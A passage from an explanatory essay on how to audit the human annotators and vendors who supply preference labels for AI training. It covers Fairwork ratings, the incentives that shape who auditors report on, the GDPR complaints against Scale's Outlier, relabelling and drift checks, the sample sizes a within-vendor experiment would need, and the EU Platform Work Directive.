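Translated gave Fairwork enough evidence to earn the point for paying at least the local minimum wage, which supports what Nvidia wrote about it. But Fairwork did not look at labels, so the six-point gap between Translated's score and Scale's doesn't show that Translated's labels were closer to Nvidia's target.

Some of the audit's criteria concern incentives that could affect labels. An annotator who can refuse a task without harming her standing doesn't have to guess at a subject she knows nothing about, and one who can appeal has less reason to copy the reviewer. Prolific earned the point for refusing tasks but not the one for appeals.

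Written rules can also improve faster than practice. The score of Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it worked with Fairwork on 14 changes, mostly to its terms of service. Fairwork says someone must now check whether the changes help workers. Its survey gives reason to doubt that they do, because 40% of respondents didn't know about any appeal process, although more than half of the platforms had one.

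The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and advocacy groups, published sourcing guidelines in 2022 for developers who buy annotation. It asks them to choose a suitable payment model and pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, select appropriate workers, give them verified instructions, and set up regular ways for them to communicate with the developer. Google described these steps in its answers to Stanford's transparency index.

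Piloting a task and verifying its instructions could improve labels as well as working conditions. A developer that watches 20 people try a task will learn how long it takes before setting a price, and may discover that half of them misread a rule. But the guidelines are only advice and don't provide for inspections. An auditor could use them as a list of records to request, such as the results of the pilot and the changes the developer made afterwards.

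### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Research on factories suggests that an audit's findings depend heavily on how the auditor gets the job. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a random sample of their readings measured again. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

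Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analyzes nearly 17,000 factory audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team was all male, and when its members had less experience or training. Unlike Duflo and colleagues, Short, Toffel and Hugill had no independent measurements, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may really have had fewer violations. Even so, comparing two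 annotation vendors using reports from two different auditors would be unwise.

Neither study involved annotators, but the incentive is easy to recognise because a vendor that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next year. A group of developers could pay into a common fund, let a third party assign the auditors, and have a second team recheck a random sample of the work. Fairwork's funders include the German development ministry, so it depends less on the platforms it rates, but it also helps platforms write the policies it later scores.

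### What workers can tell an auditor

Confidentiality agreements limit what annotators can tell an auditor. A contractor at a company like Mercor may feel free to discuss her pay but not the guidelines or the prompts, so the auditor could learn a lot about wages without learning what annotators were told to reward. The vendor can waive the agreement for the audit, but it would then know about the audit in advance.

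Advance notice can weaken factory inspections, because managers have time to unlock the fire exits and coach the workers. An annotation vendor that expects an auditor could similarly relax its target times for a week, or choose which project the auditor sees. Logs of task times and rejections from earlier months are harder to alter, if the vendor has kept them.

Workers also choose whether to answer surveys, as they did in the American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Among Fairwork's respondents, 31.2% reported that a client or platform had failed to pay them. If workers who had gone unpaid were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share would be about 18%, but if they were half as likely, it would be about 48%. The reported figure could be too low because, on 11 platforms, Fairwork recruited respondents through the platform's own interface, where workers who had quit or lost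 their accounts would probably not see the invitation.

The survey also averaged only about 49 responses per platform. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Fairwork says it doesn't aim for a representative sample and uses the answers to check the platforms' claims and identify common problems.

The person an auditor interviews may not be the person who did the labelling. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. These companies pay workers according to local wages, so a European account is valuable to workers elsewhere. An auditor who interviews the registered owner of such an account could record the wrong nationality, working hours and pay for all the work done under it.

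### The complaints against Scale AI

Workers can also ask a platform for the records it keeps on them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For an annotator, this could include task histories, quality scores and the reasons for a suspension.

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, the annotation platform that Scale AI operates. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that noyb filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, each on behalf of an individual worker. The complaints allege that Outlier put advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, made workers go through repeated face and identity checks, and ignored requests for their data. *The people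 training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that four workers say they asked for their data and received no answer.

These are allegations, and no regulator had ruled on them when the two reports appeared. Scale told Reuters that the claims were "unfounded and inaccurate" and that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale also said it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately.

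The investigators had some evidence that did not come from Scale. The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of the network traffic from one worker's computer on 22 May 2026, which reportedly showed connections to several tracking services. Such a recording is good evidence of where a browser sent data during that session, but it does not show how the company used the data or what the other contributors experienced, who number more than 900,000 according to noyb.

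Some of the disputed records would be very useful in an audit of labels. The French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and typing, which might reveal whether an annotator scrolled to the end of both answers. Scale has a separate screen-recording tool for some projects. Popular AI reports that, according to Scale's own notice, this tool takes an image about once a minute, and Scale normally deletes the images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. An auditor who arrived a month later could examine the sessions Scale had found suspicious but few of the ordinary ones.

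The monitoring that workers object to is also some of the best evidence of how carefully they read. An auditor could answer most questions with less data, such as the time spent on each comparison and a random code for each annotator. Even a complete answer to a worker's request would cover only that worker. Many workers could pool the answers they receive, but they would again be volunteers.

### Having other people label the same items

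In 2022 the vendor Surge AI rechecked the labels on 1,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, a Google dataset in which annotators had labelled the emotions in each comment. Surge judged about 30% of the labels to be badly wrong. Google's annotators were English speakers in India, and Surge blamed the errors on their unfamiliarity with American slang and the lack of context around each comment.

That explanation is plausible, but Surge changed both the annotators and the question. Its annotators judged whether an existing label was reasonable instead of choosing a label themselves. Surge also sells annotation, so it had an interest in finding that a competitor's methods produced bad labels.

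The share of labels that change when pairs are relabelled is a poor measure of systematic bias. Suppose a second pool relabels 1,000 pairs and disagrees with the original annotators on 300. If the original annotators chose the longer answer in 150 of those and the shorter in the other 150, the two pools chose the longer answer equally often overall. If the split is 190 to 110, the original annotators chose the longer answer more often by eight percentage points. Agreement is 70% in both cases, so an auditor should report the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

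An auditor can't tell from an eight-point difference alone which pool is closer to the target. To find out, the auditor can look up facts, or ask the people who wrote the developer's policy to judge a sample without seeing the earlier labels. If the target is public opinion, the second pool has to be representative of the public.

Relabelling misses any bias that the original annotators and the auditor's annotators share. If both groups follow the same guidelines, that includes bias from a misleading rule. The auditor also needs the pairs that the developer discarded. In HelpSteer3, those were the pairs on which the annotators disagreed most, so a check of the released labels would cover only the easier cases.

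Automated searches for errors have a similar limitation. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller flagged labels that were unlikely according to models trained on the same kind of data. Crowdworkers confirmed that about half of these were errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. This method works well for stray mistakes, but if most annotators prefer flattering answers, the model will learn to expect that choice, and the search is more likely to flag the labels of the few who chose the plain answer.

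### Repeated items and changes over time

Showing annotators the same items twice, as Liu and colleagues propose, helps an auditor interpret disagreement when a second pool relabels the data. If people contradict themselves on 20% of items, much of the disagreement between the pools may be random error. The check still misses anyone who follows a fixed rule. Because accounts are traded, two people who share one could also each be consistent but disagree with each other, and so look like one careless annotator.

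An auditor can test for drift, a change in how annotators judge over time, by adding the same set of items to their work every week. Ordinary labels can't isolate drift because the model's answers also change, which made the trend in Llama 2's labels hard to interpret.

A weekly check is too small to detect a slight shift. With 1,000 independent labels on the fixed items each week, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point change could easily be chance. Pooling the ten weeks before a guideline revision and the ten weeks after it reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points, which is enough to detect a change of that size. The vendor would need a large stock of fixed items, or annotators would start to remember them.

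If the labels do shift, the auditor still has to find out whether the same annotators began judging differently or the vendor brought in different annotators. Tracking individual annotators over time would separate these explanations, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets available for analysis don't reliably identify who gave each label. Timestamps are more common, but detailed task assignment logs are often missing, as are records of workload, breaks and what annotators had read before.

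A drift test also misses any bias that was present from the start. If annotators have favoured confident answers at the same rate since the first week, the test won't detect that preference.

### An experiment inside each vendor

The decisive study would randomly assign annotators to different annotation conditions and compare their labels. It should do this within each of several vendors, so that annotators in different conditions still share managers, software and clients.

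Each vendor would give half of its annotators the existing guidelines and the other half a version with one change, such as removing a rule that favours the shorter answer in a tie. For pay, it would assign half to $15 an hour and half to $1.25 per comparison. The two rates are equal at 12 comparisons an hour, so the study would test the form of payment without also testing its level.

A vendor can randomise how it builds its pool of annotators, even though nobody can assign a person a new background. It could give a random half of its applicants the usual test of agreement with the designers, and the other half a test using only items with settled answers. Those who pass would form two pools, and any difference between them would come from the choice of test.

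Crossing the two guidelines, the two payment schemes and the two pools gives eight groups. All eight would judge pairs drawn at random from the same collection, with the order of the answers shuffled. Everyone would label the same number of pairs, so that fast workers on the piece rate don't dominate their group's labels.

The researchers should decide in advance what to measure, for example how often annotators choose the longer, more flattering or more confident answer. If they tested 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% level and none had a real effect, they would still expect one to look significant by chance. They would also need pairs in which the better answer is already known, because a difference between groups of annotators shows that a condition affects their choices but not which group is right.

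It would be better to look for an effect on the labels first, and then train reward models on each group's labels to see whether it carries over. Liu and colleagues warn that a model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of annotators' effort, since it reflects many people's work at once.

Some annotators will leave before they finish. Lazear's study of windscreen installers suggests that a piece rate changes who stays, so the labels from the piece-rate half could differ because careful people quit, not because anyone became careless. A developer choosing between payment schemes may care only about the combined effect, but to separate the two, the researchers would need the early labels of those who left.

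### How many labels the experiment needs

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 50% of the time under one condition and 53% under another. The number of independent labels needed for each condition is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ sets the study's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. With rates of 0.50 and 0.53, $n$ is about 4,350.

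| Rates under the two conditions | Independent labels per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 53% | 4,350 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Crossing the conditions saves a great deal of work because the same labels serve all three comparisons. Of the 8,700 labels, half come from each version of the guidelines, half from each payment scheme and half from each pool. Testing whether one condition changes the effect of another takes more labels. For example, it would take about four times as many to detect that a new rule shifted choices by three points more under the piece rate than under the hourly wage.

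Labels from one person are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. The design effect introduced earlier accounts for this. If each annotator labels 100 pairs and the correlation between one person's choices is 0.05, each condition needs 25,900 labels from 259 people, about six times as many labels as it would need if they were independent. With 20 pairs each, 8,500 labels would be enough, but from 424 people. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a small pilot would give a better estimate.

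Wages would not be the main obstacle. At 12 comparisons an hour, the 51,800 labels for both conditions would take about 4,300 hours. That would cost about $65,000 at $15 an hour, or $520,000 at $120 an hour, the top advertised rate for software engineers.

Comparing whole vendors, each working under a single condition, would be far harder. If two labels from the same vendor had a correlation of only 0.01, and each vendor supplied 5,000 labels, each condition would need about 222,000 labels from 45 vendors. The two conditions together would need 90 suitable vendors, which probably do not exist. Randomising within each vendor avoids this problem because whatever its annotators have in common affects both sides of the comparison.

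Annotators at the same vendor may talk. If a worker with the old guidelines shares a tip with a friend who has the new ones, the two groups' choices become more alike and the study underestimates the effect. Assigning whole teams to one set of guidelines reduces this sharing between groups but increases the design effect. The researchers would also have to check for people who work through two accounts, since they could be assigned to both groups.

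### Access, and the new European rules

An outside team would need to control which guidelines, screening test and payment scheme each annotator receives. It would also need all the unfiltered labels, a random code for each annotator, timestamps, and records of who failed the tests or left. The developer and the vendor would have to agree in advance that the team may publish whatever it finds. Annotators should know that conditions vary and should be free to decline without losing other work.

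A developer could run this study now, and outsiders could run a smaller one by recruiting participants on a site such as Prolific. The smaller study would show whether a rule or a piece rate can shift preference labels at all, but it would not measure the effect among professionals whom a vendor has screened and trained for months.

Companies have given outsiders much less than this. The research organisation SOMO asked several of them about their treatment of data workers, and Tech Policy Press's *Data work is too secretive* quotes the replies. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025, and Scale AI said its contractors choose when and how much they work. An outsider can't check either reply without pay records or the workers' schedules.

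The EU's Platform Work Directive will require platforms to explain the automated systems that assign work or make decisions about workers, and will give workers the right to contest significant decisions and have a human review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If software suspended an annotator covered by the directive, the annotator could demand a reason, which would help an auditor learn which behaviour the vendor punishes.

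The Directive also presumes that a person is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform proves otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*. Many annotators are contractors, so this presumption could matter as much to them as the rules on software. The Directive covers online work as well as deliveries, but only work done in the EU, so it does not directly help an annotator in Nairobi.

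Most annotators in Europe also have to wait. Only four member states wrote the Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) also lists Lithuania. Germany had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). A directive is addressed to governments, so workers in the other countries generally can't enforce it against a private company until their own country has written it into law.

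The Directive could hinder an audit because it prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This protects annotators from intrusive surveillance, but it would also stop a platform from automatically tracking distress to test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis. Researchers would probably have to ask volunteers how they felt.

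Public authorities will receive more information than workers do. Platforms must tell them how many people work through the platform in each country and on what contractual terms, and the authorities can ask for further details, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including mandatory data sharing requirements*. An authority could use those figures to find out where a vendor's European annotators are, which developers often leave out of their own reports. The Directive does not require platforms to hand over their preference labels or their clients' guidelines, or to let anyone assign those guidelines at random.
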